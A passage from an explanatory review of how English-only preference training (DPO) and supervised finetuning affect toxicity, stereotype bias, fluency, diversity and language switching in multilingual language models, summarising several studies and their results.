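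*MaPPO* (2025) summarises an argument from a 2024 paper by Rafailov and others that the fall in the preferred answers' probability is inevitable. Across many texts written by the reference model, the average log-probability must be lower under any different model than under the reference model itself. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred answers with SFT before DPO begins, so those answers resemble its own texts and should lose probability too. But this argument concerns the average over everything the model might write, and particular answers can still gain. Razin and colleagues found that preferred answers became more likely when the pairs differed enough. Changing the loss can also help. In Mouiche and Bahi's comparison, a variant called IPO limited the fall to about 1, and another, Cal-DPO, produced a rise of about 1.

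On this account, preference pairs that contrast abuse with harmless text should cause less trouble than pairs of polite answers that differ only in a subtle bias, like the BiasDPO example about gender sensitivity training.

### The reference model and languages outside the data

The reference model is in the DPO loss to keep the trained model close to the original. Rafailov and colleagues derive the loss from an objective in which the model earns a reward r for good answers and pays a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

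KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average of ln(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over answers y that π writes

The divergence is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities. The best possible model under this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r / β), which is the answer's original probability multiplied by a factor that grows with the reward.

However, the objective averages the penalty only over the prompts in the dataset. Two models that assign identical probabilities to every answer to every English training prompt have the same penalty and the same DPO loss, even if one responds to Hindi prompts as it did before training and the other answers them in English. Even for English prompts, the DPO loss compares the model with the reference model only on the two stored answers, not on other text the model might write. The reference term therefore adds no separate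 constraint on Hindi, and ordinary SFT has no reference term. A low learning rate or a short run will still limit changes in every language, including Hindi.

### Forgetting after training on one language

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when later training damages an earlier ability. During pretraining, a mistake in German raises the loss and the next updates correct it, but the model's German can deteriorate during English-only finetuning without affecting the loss.

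Training a model on English can change its German output because the two languages share parameters. In Ren and Sutherland's analysis, the effect of one training step on a different prompt depends on the learning rate, the size of the model's error on the training example, and how strongly the two prompts rely on the same parameters. For example, training a model that recognises handwritten digits on a picture of a 4 also makes it more likely to call a 9 a 4. Similarly, training a language model to write English after an English prompt could make English more likely after a German one. This is an extrapolation, because their experiments used only English text. But harm reduction also needs shared parameters to reach other languages. English preference training seems to work partly through neurons that respond to toxicity in several languages, so it would be surprising if nothing else carried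 over.

A small change could be enough to switch the output language. Suppose a model begins its answer to a German prompt with a German word 95% of the time and an English word 5% of the time. If training multiplies the odds of an English start by 20, the answer starts in English 51% of the time. After an English first word, the model is likely to continue in English. Its ability to write German may be unchanged. Researchers could check by supplying the first few German words of the answer. If the model continues in fluent German, training has changed its choice of language more than its ability to write German.

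DPO on English pairs should cause less switching into English than SFT. Training on the preferred answer makes English more likely and training on the rejected one makes it less likely, so the two effects partly cancel, whereas SFT has no rejected answer to offset the increase.

### Why preference training might narrow a model's output

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early systematic comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model trains to earn high scores from a reward model that has learned people's preferences. DPO has the same objective but no separate reward model. The researchers trained LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, to summarise Reddit posts, and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. Summaries of the same post varied much less after RLHF than after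 SFT, both in wording and in meaning as measured by embeddings. Variety across summaries of different posts fell by less.

Two other results from Kirk and colleagues fit the predictions less well. Initial tests on instruction following showed no meaningful difference in diversity, perhaps because the measures suit short texts better. Strengthening the KL penalty also made summaries of the same post even less varied, although it should have kept the model closer to the more varied SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues had described the penalty as a way to maintain diversity.

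One theory blames the direction of the penalty. KL divergence isn't symmetric. RLHF uses the "reverse" direction, which averages over what the new model writes. The "forward" direction, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over what the reference model writes. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equally often, and the new model increasingly favours one of them:

| New model's probabilities | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
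|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 0.9999 and 0.0001 | 0.69 | 3.91 |

Reverse KL can't exceed 0.69 here, however rare the second answer becomes. With β = 0.1, the penalty for dropping that answer completely is less than 0.07 in reward. Forward KL grows without limit as the answer becomes rarer. SFT behaves like forward KL because its loss becomes very large if the model gives almost no probability to any of the training texts. This loss pushes the model to cover the variety in the data.

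*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing of outputs to reverse KL. But *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that a forward KL penalty also allows a model to settle on one strategy if its reward is high enough. In the two-answer example, the paper's formulas imply that the better answer reaches 99% probability once its reward is ahead by about 4.9, compared with 0.46 under reverse KL. The direction of the penalty therefore matters a good deal, but it doesn't fully explain the narrowing. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) defends the reverse penalty by proving that it keeps every answer's probability above zero. This is correct but a weak guarantee, since a probability of 0.0001 would satisfy it. The theory also applies only loosely to DPO, which never computes the divergence over all possible outputs.

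Another theory attributes the loss of diversity to the preferences of the people who rate the answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Zhang and others that raters favour answers that are more probable under a base model (one with pretraining only), even when the alternatives are equally correct. A reward model that learned these preferences perfectly would also learn the bias, so collecting more ratings would not remove it.

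If the reward includes a bonus of β × ln π_ref(y | x) for typical text, the factor exp(r / β) in the formula for the best possible model contributes a second π_ref. This in effect squares the original probabilities and rescales them to sum to 100%. Four equally good answers with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% would end up at about 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%.

Newer studies mostly find that training makes outputs less varied, but they don't always attribute this to the same stage. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, sampled ten answers per prompt from two versions of Llama 3 8B. On average, the base version's answers fell into 8.13 groups with distinct meanings, and the instruction-tuned version's into 2.58. The tuned answers also scored far higher for quality (7.62 against 1.28), so some of the lost variety was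 probably bad answers. This comparison measures the combined effect of all of Meta's finetuning. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu that separates the stages and finds that SFT preserves diversity while DPO reduces it.

SFT can raise or lower diversity, according to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*. Some models' outputs start out more varied than the texts they are meant to imitate, and SFT then makes them less varied. A drop in diversity after SFT may simply mean that the model has matched a narrow dataset.

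### Predictions for other languages

If a developer fine-tunes a multilingual model on English data alone, DPO should reduce toxicity in other languages more than SFT, because DPO directly lowers the probability of harmful text. SFT should make the model answer in English more often. Researchers can test both predictions by training one copy of the same model with each method and giving both copies the same prompts.

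If forgetting results from a lack of German in the training data, adding ordinary German text should protect the model's German better than raising β, which limits changes to its German only indirectly. The added text need not relate to safety.

Preference training should reduce the variety among several answers to the same prompt, which new-word share would not detect. Long DPO runs should also make text more repetitive, especially when the model would hardly ever write the rejected answers itself. This may often be true of machine translations into a low-resource language. Because repetition lowers perplexity, the damage could even look like an improvement in fluency.

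The theory doesn't determine whether DPO makes a model's German less fluent. When DPO lowers the probability of preferred answers, the lost probability could go to equally good German sentences, to repetitive ones or to English. New-word share could rise or fall, since squeezing encourages repetition but training might also stop a model from copying its prompt.

The losses also don't determine which languages will degrade most, because that depends on how a particular model shares its parameters between languages. Dutch probably shares more parameters with English than Hausa does, so training in English might both improve and damage Dutch more. But the model's weaker ability in Hausa could make Hausa easier to damage, as Dan and colleagues expect.

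## English preference training tested in seventeen languages

In 2024, Li, Yong and Bach were the first to show that DPO on English text alone can make a model less toxic in other languages. Earlier results had given little reason to expect this, since refusal training had carried over poorly from English, and supervised finetuning against toxicity had also done so in a 2023 study by Dementieva and others. In the six models that Li, Yong and Bach trained, expected maximum toxicity fell by 44% to 69%. Perplexity rose in all six, and the wording became less varied in four.

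### Training pairs written by GPT-2

The training data come from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, and consist of 24,576 English prompts with two continuations each. The prompts are sentences from Wikipedia, and GPT-2 generated both continuations. It produced the preferred one by taking the most likely token at every step, and the rejected one with a classifier steering it towards toxic text. This meant nobody had to write toxic text or rank the continuations by hand.

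One text in each pair is meant to be abusive and the other harmless, so the near-identical answers that caused problems in Razin and colleagues' work should be rare. But the preferred text is also about as predictable as GPT-2 could make it. A model might learn to prefer wording that is predictable as well as harmless, which would reduce diversity for a reason unrelated to toxicity. None of the six models was GPT-2, so they all trained on texts they had not written, which is when the squeezing effect should be strongest.

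Four of the models were built to cover many languages: mGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, BLOOM with 1.7 and 7.1 billion, and Aya-23 with 8 billion. Llama 2 (7 billion) and Llama 3 (8 billion) were trained mostly on English. The researchers adjusted every parameter of mGPT and the smaller BLOOM. For the other four models, they trained only adapters, small add-ons that amount to less than 2% of the parameters. Training took less than 12 hours for the small models and about 24 hours for most of the large ones.

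They tested the models on RTP-LX prompts in the seventeen languages that Perspective API could score, including English.

### Results for the six models

Each cell gives the average over the seventeen languages before and after training. The third column is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5.

| Model | Expected maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation (%) | Perplexity | Distinct-1 | Distinct-2 |
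|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT 1.3B | 0.502 → 0.157 | 46.8 → 3.9 | 18.74 → 23.68 | 0.520 → 0.487 | 0.825 → 0.807 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 0.493 → 0.185 | 45.6 → 6.3 | 18.56 → 25.38 | 0.518 → 0.522 | 0.816 → 0.819 |
| BLOOM 7.1B | 0.517 → 0.269 | 49.2 → 14.5 | 19.07 → 21.59 | 0.513 → 0.520 | 0.810 → 0.812 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.557 → 0.314 | 55.5 → 21.4 | 14.31 → 17.01 | 0.569 → 0.530 | 0.801 → 0.756 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.613 → 0.298 | 64.2 → 20.1 | 16.27 → 19.93 | 0.527 → 0.475 | 0.803 → 0.743 |
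| Aya-23 8B | 0.559 → 0.303 | 56.8 → 23.2 | 15.84 → 18.32 | 0.509 → 0.428 | 0.781 → 0.660 |

The reduction in toxicity is large enough that classifier errors are unlikely to explain it. Toxicity also fell in the two Llama models, which had seen little non-English text. Neplenbroek and colleagues later trained other models on the same pairs and confirmed that toxicity falls in languages other than English. Training on harmless English text alone may not be enough to reduce toxicity. In *Breaking mBad!*, Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025) used supervised finetuning to train Aya Expanse on 300 harmless English sentences, and the model's average toxicity across seven languages rose by about 2 points on a 100-point scale.

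Training changed how mGPT continued a prompt containing a threat to kill gay people. In Spanish, the model originally continued with an insult. After training, it closed the quotation, added "he claimed", and reported that the president had confirmed the deaths of the young people, all in grammatical Spanish in the style of a news story. In Chinese, the speaker now promised to put his victims on trial and added that they had done nothing wrong, which is milder but makes little sense. Perplexity could rise in both cases, though only the Chinese text is clearly worse writing.

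Perplexity rose by 13% (BLOOM 7.1B) to 37% (BLOOM 1.7B). Toxicity fell most in mGPT, BLOOM 1.7B and Llama 3, which also had the three largest increases in perplexity. This is weak evidence of a trade-off because only six models were tested, but it is consistent with the learning-rate experiment described below.

Diversity, as measured by Distinct-2, fell by 15% for Aya-23, 7% for Llama 3, 6% for Llama 2 and 2% for mGPT, but rose very slightly for both BLOOM models. Li, Yong and Bach say the loss is greatest in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and connect it with the loss of diversity that Kirk and colleagues found in English summaries. But BLOOM 7.1B lost no diversity, so size can't be the whole explanation. The direction of the change may also depend on the measure, since Neplenbroek and colleagues found an increase in new-word share.

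Repetitive text normally has lower perplexity, but Aya-23's output became both more repetitive and harder for the scoring model to predict. Something other than repetition must have raised the perplexity, and the repetition may have offset part of the increase.

The researchers did not measure language consistency, so the table can't reveal whether any model began to switch to English.

BLOOM 7.1B was tested on three knowledge tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese. Ten of the twelve scores rose after training, and none changed by more than 0.7 percentage points. HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible ending for a passage, is the most useful of these tests because BLOOM 7.1B scored high enough for a decline to be visible. It chose correctly about half the time in Chinese and 47% of the time in Vietnamese, well above the 25% expected from guessing. However, this model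 also had the smallest rise in perplexity and no loss of diversity, so Aya-23 would have been a harder test of whether the training reduces knowledge.

### Changing the learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Li, Yong and Bach trained mGPT at five rates, from 1e-7 to 1e-5. As the rate increased, toxicity fell and perplexity rose. The mGPT result in the table comes from the highest rate, so it has the largest drop in toxicity and the largest increase in perplexity of the five. A developer who wanted to protect fluency could choose a lower rate and accept more toxicity.

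The researchers attribute the rise in perplexity to the abusive test prompts, not to worse writing. They add that perplexities before and after training largely overlap, with most between 10 and 30. But the median and the quartiles all rose, so the increase did not come from a few broken texts.

The learning-rate experiment can't test their explanation, because a higher rate would raise perplexity both by making the model avoid abusive content more often and by doing more damage to its other abilities. Comparing the increases on abusive and mild prompts could have helped separate these effects, but the paper reports only the combined figures.

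Perplexity also rises on Wikipedia text, which contains few insults for a model to avoid, so abusive prompts don't seem to be the only cause. After Lee and colleagues trained GPT-2 on these pairs, its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 21.7 to 23.34, or about 8%. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) repeated the training with larger models. Converted from the logarithms they reported, perplexity rose from about 7 to 15 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 100 to 172 for Gemma 2 2B, and from 5.8 to 7.5 for Mistral 7B.

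This still isn't direct evidence of less fluent writing. In the neutral tests, perplexity measures how well the trained model predicts text that people wrote, whereas Li, Yong and Bach had a separate model score what the trained model wrote. Squeezing could raise perplexity on human text without making the output ungrammatical, because a model that concentrates probability on certain phrasings gives less to the others that people use. When Yang and colleagues had the models continue Wikipedia sentences, the word overlap with the real continuations hardly changed, going from 0.225 to 0.221 for Llama 3.1 8B. All of these tests were also in English, the language of the training pairs.

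So the prompts probably explain some, but not all, of the rise that Li, Yong and Bach found.

### Full finetuning and small adapters

After training, the two fully finetuned models produced toxic continuations for 3.9% and 6.3% of prompts, while the four trained with adapters did so for between 14.5% and 23.2%. The adapters were used on the larger models, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the training method and how much from model size.

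Li, Yong and Bach therefore trained BLOOM 1.7B with full finetuning and with adapters, using the same settings and number of steps. The version with adapters remained more toxic. They attribute this to adapters having fewer trainable parameters, which seems reasonable, although a learning rate that suits full finetuning may be too low for adapters.

Perplexity rose by 13% to 22% in the models that used adapters, compared with 26% and 37% in the other two, but adapters also removed less toxicity. The smaller loss of fluency may only mean that adapters changed the models less, as a lower learning rate would. Testing this would require comparing the two methods at equal toxicity. Adapters did not protect diversity, as the three models that lost the most diversity all used them.

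### How English training reaches other languages

Li, Yong and Bach looked inside mGPT for the cause of the transfer. A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it represents a token as a list of numbers, the hidden state, and part of the layer consists of thousands of neurons that add to this state. Each neuron has two lists of numbers of its own. One, the key vector k, determines what the neuron responds to. The other, the value vector v, is what it adds to the hidden state x:

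output of the neurons = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_m v_m, where a_j = g(k_j · x)

The activation a_j is large when the hidden state closely matches the neuron's key vector. The function g leaves large positive matches almost unchanged and reduces negative ones to nearly zero. Since the layer's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, researchers can examine or change one contribution at a time. mGPT has 24 layers with 8,192 of these neurons each, or 196,608 in total.

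To find the neurons that produce toxic text, the researchers first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden states, on English comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. The probe's input was the average hidden state in the last layer. The probe classified 94.3% of held-out comments correctly, but a classifier that called every comment harmless would have scored about 90%, because that was the share of harmless comments in the dataset. On a separate test set, the probe gave a toxic comment a higher score than a harmless one about 86% of the time.

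The probe is a list of numbers that represents a direction in the model's hidden states. The researchers ranked all the value vectors by how closely they pointed in that direction and kept the top 100. They then gave mGPT English prompts from RTP-LX and found that 36 of the 100 corresponding neurons had a positive average activation over the next 20 tokens.

To see what these neurons do, the researchers converted each value vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens often had similar meanings in several languages. One neuron promotes words for sex and pornography in English, Malay, Arabic and Russian, and another promotes words for corruption and propaganda. The neurons' key vectors also respond to prompts in many languages, although the search used only English. The paper calls this combination of multilingual key and value vectors "dual multilinguality".

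Next, the researchers suppressed the 36 neurons by subtracting a fixed amount from their activations while the model generated text. Average toxicity across the seventeen languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. The neurons make up less than 0.02% of the total, and the experiment changed none of the model's parameters. The result is good evidence that the model uses some of the same neurons to produce toxic text in different languages.

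Finally, Li, Yong and Bach compared activations before and after DPO. Before training, the 36 neurons were active in many languages, and afterwards their average activation was lower in all of those languages. They conclude that English DPO works in other languages by suppressing these shared neurons.

### Problems with the neuron explanation

The suppression experiment shows that lowering these activations can reduce toxicity, but the amount subtracted may have been much larger than the change DPO causes, so DPO may reduce toxicity mainly in another way.

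Yang and colleagues tested this more directly in four models. In each model before DPO, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked mainly through these neurons, this change should have reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO does. In Llama 3.1 8B, toxicity fell only from 0.496 to 0.488, compared with 0.241 after DPO. Across the four models, the neurons accounted for 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect on toxicity.

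DPO seems instead to change nearly all the neurons slightly. Just over half of them then push the model less towards toxicity and the rest push it more, but the reductions outweigh the increases. When Yang and colleagues copied over the changes in all the neurons that pushed less, they reproduced most or all of DPO's effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, toxicity fell to 0.278.

These experiments tested only English and did not include mGPT, so they don't rule out a larger role for the 36 neurons in that model or in other languages. The share was highest in GPT-2, the oldest and smallest of the four models, and mGPT is closer in size to GPT-2 than to Llama 3.1 8B. But for current models, the safer conclusion is that languages share a broad representation of toxicity, which DPO shifts through many small changes.

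Later studies support the idea of sharing but find it is only partial. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) examined toxic comments in 13 languages with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's hidden state into thousands of separate features. In two Qwen3 models, the features most specific to toxic text overlapped most between European languages and much less between distant ones. Features found in English identified toxic text well in Russian and French, but considerably less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic. The overlap was greatest in the middle layers. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found a similar pattern for features related to harmful and harmless requests, with almost no sharing in the early layers.

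Basu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *SEDATE*, report a set of neurons that respond to aggressive text in all seven languages they used to find them. The seven results are not fully independent, because they machine-translated the English texts into the other six languages, so all seven sets covered the same topics. The "aggressive" texts also came from a dataset of harmful technical questions, not insults. The finding is some evidence that models represent harmful content similarly across languages, but little evidence about how they represent everyday abuse in Japanese or Italian.

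### Why shared neurons don't explain the loss of fluency

Shared neurons can explain why English preference training against insults also makes German insults less likely. The training reduces a signal that makes insults more likely in both languages. This doesn't explain which German words replace the insults.

Li, Yong and Bach report only toxicity for the suppression experiment, not perplexity or distinct-n, so we don't know whether switching off the 36 neurons made mGPT's writing worse. Basu and colleagues say that suppressing aggression neurons alone tends to produce broken or evasive text, so they also steer the model towards harmless text. If the same is true of mGPT, some of the drop in toxicity to 0.032 could come from text that is harmless because it says very little.

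Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that much of the rise in perplexity comes from changes DPO makes that don't reduce toxicity. When they copied over only the changes that reduced toxicity in Llama 3.1 8B, its log-perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed at 1.94, compared with 2.69 after full DPO. So most of the reduction in toxicity was possible without any rise in perplexity, at least on neutral English text. However, the overlap between the model's output and real Wikipedia continuations fell from 0.225 to 0.207, a larger drop than with DPO.

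Some of the 36 neurons also promote words that aren't abusive. One that the researchers label as sexual content mainly promotes ordinary words for women and girls in about a dozen languages. Another promotes "gay" and "lesbian" along with words for pornography. The researchers give no toxic theme for at least 13 of the 36. Suppressing such neurons could make harmless text about women or gay people less likely, much as Xu and colleagues found in English, and distinct-n wouldn't detect the change.

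### Predicting which languages benefit

If shared representations cause the transfer, English training should help most in the languages that a model represents most like English. Li, Yong and Bach tested this with bilingual sentence retrieval. They took 200 toxic RTP-LX prompts with translations and checked how often the model's representation of a prompt in another language was closest to that of its English equivalent. They calculated this accuracy at every layer and averaged the results.

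For mGPT, retrieval accuracy correlated strongly with the percentage fall in expected maximum toxicity (r = 0.73) and accounted for about half of the variation in that fall between languages. The correlation was 0.59 for BLOOM 1.7B, 0.66 for BLOOM 7.1B and 0.78 for Llama 2. Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Dutch, Swedish, German and French had high retrieval accuracy in mGPT and large reductions in toxicity. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest reductions.

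Many other differences between these groups could produce the same correlation. The languages that benefited most use the Latin alphabet and share many words with English. The four that benefited least had the least text in mGPT's pretraining data. Czech uses the Latin alphabet and is distantly related to English, yet it benefited little, which suggests that the amount of pretraining text matters more than the script. But one language isn't enough to be sure. Hindi's result may also be partly a measurement problem, because Perspective API seems to miss a lot of Hindi abuse.

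The researchers did not correlate retrieval accuracy with changes in perplexity or diversity, so their results don't show whether languages close to English, which might gain the most from English training, also lose the most fluency. Retrieval accuracy may not reliably predict the reduction in toxicity, since Neplenbroek and colleagues could replicate the correlation between the two only in Gemma 2 9B and its base version.

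## Supervised and preference training compared across twenty languages

Li, Yong and Bach trained their models only with DPO and did not check which language the models answered in. In July 2025, Neplenbroek and colleagues published a study that also tested supervised finetuning and checked the language of the answers. DPO on English text reduced toxicity in other languages, by 40% in one model, while supervised finetuning on harmless English comments increased it. Supervised finetuning reduced stereotype bias, but the models then switched language more often and did worse on a knowledge test.

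### Four models and four English datasets

The study covers English and nineteen other languages, but no single test covers all twenty. The toxicity test is limited to languages that Perspective API supports, StereoSet covers six languages, and MBBQ covers four. An average over "the non-English languages" therefore includes a different set of languages on each test.

The researchers began with seven instruction-tuned models and dropped Llama 3, Mistral 0.3 and the smaller Gemma 2 because these often answered in the wrong language before any further training. That left Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 9B, and Aya 23 and Aya Expanse, which Cohere built for 23 languages. The choice was practical, since there is little point in measuring a model's fluency in Hindi if it rarely writes Hindi. But it removed the models most likely to switch languages, so the results may understate how much English training encourages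 switching in general.

Each model trained separately on four English datasets, two against stereotypes and two against toxicity.

*Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (2022) introduced Panda, a dataset of 98,583 pairs of text snippets, and used it for supervised finetuning. Each pair contains an original snippet and an annotator's rewrite that refers to a different group. One rewrite changes "him" and "he" to "them" and "they". It also corrects a typing error and adds missing capital letters, so a model can learn tidier English from it as well as different pronouns.

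The dataset in *BiasDPO* (Allam, 2024) is much smaller, with just over 1,100 prompts about gender, race and religion, each paired with a biased and an unbiased answer. Allam wrote some of the prompts and used GPT-4 to generate the rest. One prompt asks whether "he" or "she" fits a sentence about a nurse. The unbiased answer is that the pronoun cannot be determined, and the biased answer is "she", because nurses are usually women.

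For toxicity, the supervised dataset consisted of the harmless news comments from Jigsaw. The preference dataset, which the paper calls DetoxDPO, consisted of the 24,576 pairs from Lee and colleagues that Li, Yong and Bach had also used.

The researchers also ran supervised finetuning on only the preferred answers from BiasDPO and DetoxDPO. These runs compare supervised finetuning with DPO on the same preferred texts. Without them, any difference between the two methods could come from using different datasets.

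The table gives the main results for the instruction-tuned models in languages other than English. The paper shows most of these results only as charts, so the table gives only the direction of each change. A dash means that the researchers describe no clear change.

| Training | Harm | Language consistency | Fluency | New-word share | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Panda | Bias fell in nearly all cases | Fell | – | Fell | Fell |
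| DPO on BiasDPO | Bias fell in the Aya models | – | Fell in the Aya models | Rose | – |
| SFT on Jigsaw comments or preferred DetoxDPO answers | Toxicity rose | Fell | Rose | Fell | Fell |
| DPO on DetoxDPO | Toxicity fell in all four models | Fell in Llama 3.1 | Fell in the Aya models | Rose | – |

### Stereotypes

Supervised finetuning on Panda reduced bias on CrowS-Pairs, StereoSet and MBBQ in nearly every model. DPO on BiasDPO reduced bias on all three tests in the two Aya models, almost as much as finetuning on Panda did, but had much less effect on the other models. DPO was also more effective in English than in other languages.

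When both methods used BiasDPO, DPO did better than supervised finetuning on the preferred answers, which did not effectively reduce bias. The success of the Panda runs in reducing stereotypes therefore seems to come from the dataset rather than from supervised finetuning itself. Panda has about ninety times as many pairs as BiasDPO and contains sentences much like those in CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet.

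BiasDPO might also work better with other settings. When Allam trained Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion parameters, accuracy on an English test of biased question answering rose from 50% to 65%. Allam got this result using the IPO variant of the loss with β = 0.01, and lower values of β generally reduced bias more. Neplenbroek and colleagues used β = 0.1, which lets the model change less for a given reward.

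They suggest that a larger BiasDPO dataset might have matched the effect of DetoxDPO. This is possible, but the amount of training was already similar. Twenty passes through BiasDPO's 1,100 pairs make about 22,000 training examples, compared with 24,576 in the single pass through DetoxDPO. If dataset size was the problem, the model needed more varied examples rather than more training steps. Learning what makes a polite answer biased may also be harder than learning to avoid swear words.

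The effect of Panda, a dataset covering gender, race and age, differed by type of bias. In Llama 3.1, gender bias on StereoSet fell in all six languages, and bias about professions followed a similar pattern, although Panda doesn't address it directly. Racial bias fell in English, Korean and Turkish, and somewhat in Spanish, but not in French or German. Religious bias, which Panda doesn't cover, fell only in English and Spanish.

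On MBBQ, training on Panda reduced only age and gender bias in English. In the other languages, it reduced most other types too, and the overall improvement was larger than in English, especially in Dutch and Turkish. The researchers conclude that debiasing can reduce types of bias that the training data doesn't cover, particularly in cross-lingual transfer.

Panda also made the models worse at answering questions, which suggests a less encouraging explanation. A model that answers more randomly will favour stereotypes less consistently, so if the damage was greater in Dutch and Turkish than in English, bias scores could fall further there without the model having learned anything about those stereotypes. The researchers partly guard against this with a control version of MBBQ that replaces the social groups with ordinary first names. They calculate bias only from questions that the model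 can answer in this version. That should remove many of the questions a model no longer understands, although a model can still get a control question right by luck. CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet have no such check, and random guessing also looks unbiased on them.

### Harmless comments made the models more toxic

Supervised finetuning on Jigsaw's harmless comments raised the average toxicity of Aya Expanse in other languages by 13%, from 0.472 to 0.535. Training on the preferred DetoxDPO answers, which are also meant to be harmless, raised toxicity too. Removing insults from the training text was therefore not enough to make the models less likely to write them.

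The choice of training text explains part of this. Every preferred DetoxDPO answer is GPT-2's most likely continuation of a Wikipedia sentence. For example, the preferred continuation of a passage about a song's chart performance says that the song's reception was so great that it "was included into a number of singles in the '90s", and then calls the article a translation from Russian. A model that imitates such answers learns to continue a text roughly as GPT-2 would. GPT-2's continuations of Wikipedia sentences are harmless but not very sensible. When a prompt ends partway through an insult, however, GPT-2 tends to complete the insult, as it does in examples from Lee and colleagues.

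The Jigsaw comments have a similar limitation. They are examples of polite writing but not of polite responses to abuse. A model that learns to produce whatever fits the preceding text will often continue an abusive prompt with abuse.

Copying may have made this worse. Before finetuning, some of the most toxic continuations repeated the prompt, and models trained on Jigsaw comments repeated toxic parts of the prompt more often than the other finetuned models did. On neutral prompts, the Jigsaw-trained models' share of new words fell and their text became more predictable, as would be expected if they copied more. Copying an RTP-LX prompt also makes a model look toxic. Copying could therefore explain all three changes, although the researchers don't report how much of the toxic text was copied.

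The rise in fluency therefore shouldn't count as much of a benefit. It also applies only to continuations in the right language, which supervised finetuning made less common.

### Preference training reduced toxicity in all four models

DPO on DetoxDPO reduced average toxicity in other languages from 0.472 to 0.284 (40%) in Aya Expanse and from 0.539 to 0.341 (37%) in Llama 3.1. It also reduced toxicity in Aya 23 and Gemma 2 9B. The paper gives Gemma's starting toxicity as 0.481 in one table and 0.495 in another, so differences of about 0.01 are weak evidence. The reductions in Aya Expanse and Llama 3.1 are more than ten times that size.

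Cohere had already given Aya Expanse preference training and safety training in several languages, but English DPO still removed a large part of the remaining toxicity. Both Aya models continued to answer in the language of the prompt as often as before, so the reduction can't have come from switching to English.

Llama 3.1 switched languages more often, which could have exaggerated the improvement. But counting continuations in every language changed the averages by at most 0.05, while the model's toxicity fell by almost 0.2, so most of the reduction must have another cause.

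The drawback in the Aya models was higher perplexity on neutral prompts. This is better evidence of lost fluency than the increase Li, Yong and Bach found on abusive prompts. However, the share of new words also rose, so the models may just have copied less of their prompts. By reading a few dozen continuations, a native speaker could probably tell whether fluency had fallen, but the researchers' manual analysis concentrated on toxic prompts.

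DPO reduced toxicity more than supervised finetuning did, and supervised finetuning caused more widespread switching into the wrong language. Both results agree with predictions from the training objectives. However, Llama 3.1 still sometimes switched languages after DPO.

### Reading the continuations

One of the researchers and an outside annotator read the 100 most toxic and 100 least toxic continuations that each original model generated in English and two other languages, then read the finetuned models' continuations of the same prompts.

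Before finetuning, the least toxic continuations often treated the abusive prompt as a quotation or a headline. Aya 23, for example, completed one obscene call to action as a statement about making a difference and attributed it to the comedian John Oliver. DPO preserved this pattern and seems to have made it more common. Given a prompt insulting a group of people, Aya Expanse continued the tirade before DPO. After DPO, it added two more words of the insult and then described this as "the message from a Canadian family".

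The models given supervised finetuning on the preferred DetoxDPO answers wrote the most explicit abuse, including slurs. The Jigsaw-trained models often avoided slurs but remained hostile. One prompt quotes an antisemitic letter whose writer "just wanted" to tell its targets something. The Jigsaw-trained version of Llama 3.1 continued it with a threat that they were at the top of his list.

DPO did not always produce harmless text either. Its version of the same letter accuses Jews of stealing "our heritage" and promises to take it back. This continuation is plainly antisemitic, but it contains no swear words, and a classifier might rate it as fairly mild without the prompt. The low toxicity scores after DPO may therefore partly reflect a change in vocabulary. The researchers chose extreme cases to read, so their examples don't show how common this is.

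An Italian example shows how supervised finetuning and DPO affected output language. The prompt is an antisemitic threat in quotation marks, followed by the words for "the man". Gemma 2 9B originally repeated the threat in Italian. After either kind of supervised finetuning against toxicity, it repeated the threat in English. After DPO, it wrote a link to an article and the beginning of an Italian headline about antisemitic threats. The 20-token limit cuts the headline off after "un uomo gri". The paper translates this as "a gray man", but it is more likely to be the start of "un uomo grida" (a man shouts).

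More generally, the annotators found that models trained with supervised finetuning used more English phrases than those trained with DPO when responding to prompts in other languages. This supports the automatic language scores, which can miss stray English words in languages with a Latin script. But the annotators read responses in only two languages besides English, with only one person reading each.

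### How quickly the changes appeared

The researchers saved ten versions of Llama 3.1 during training on each dataset. Under supervised finetuning, harm and text quality changed substantially within the first 20% to 30% of training. With Panda, bias, language consistency and the share of new words all dropped sharply in this period.

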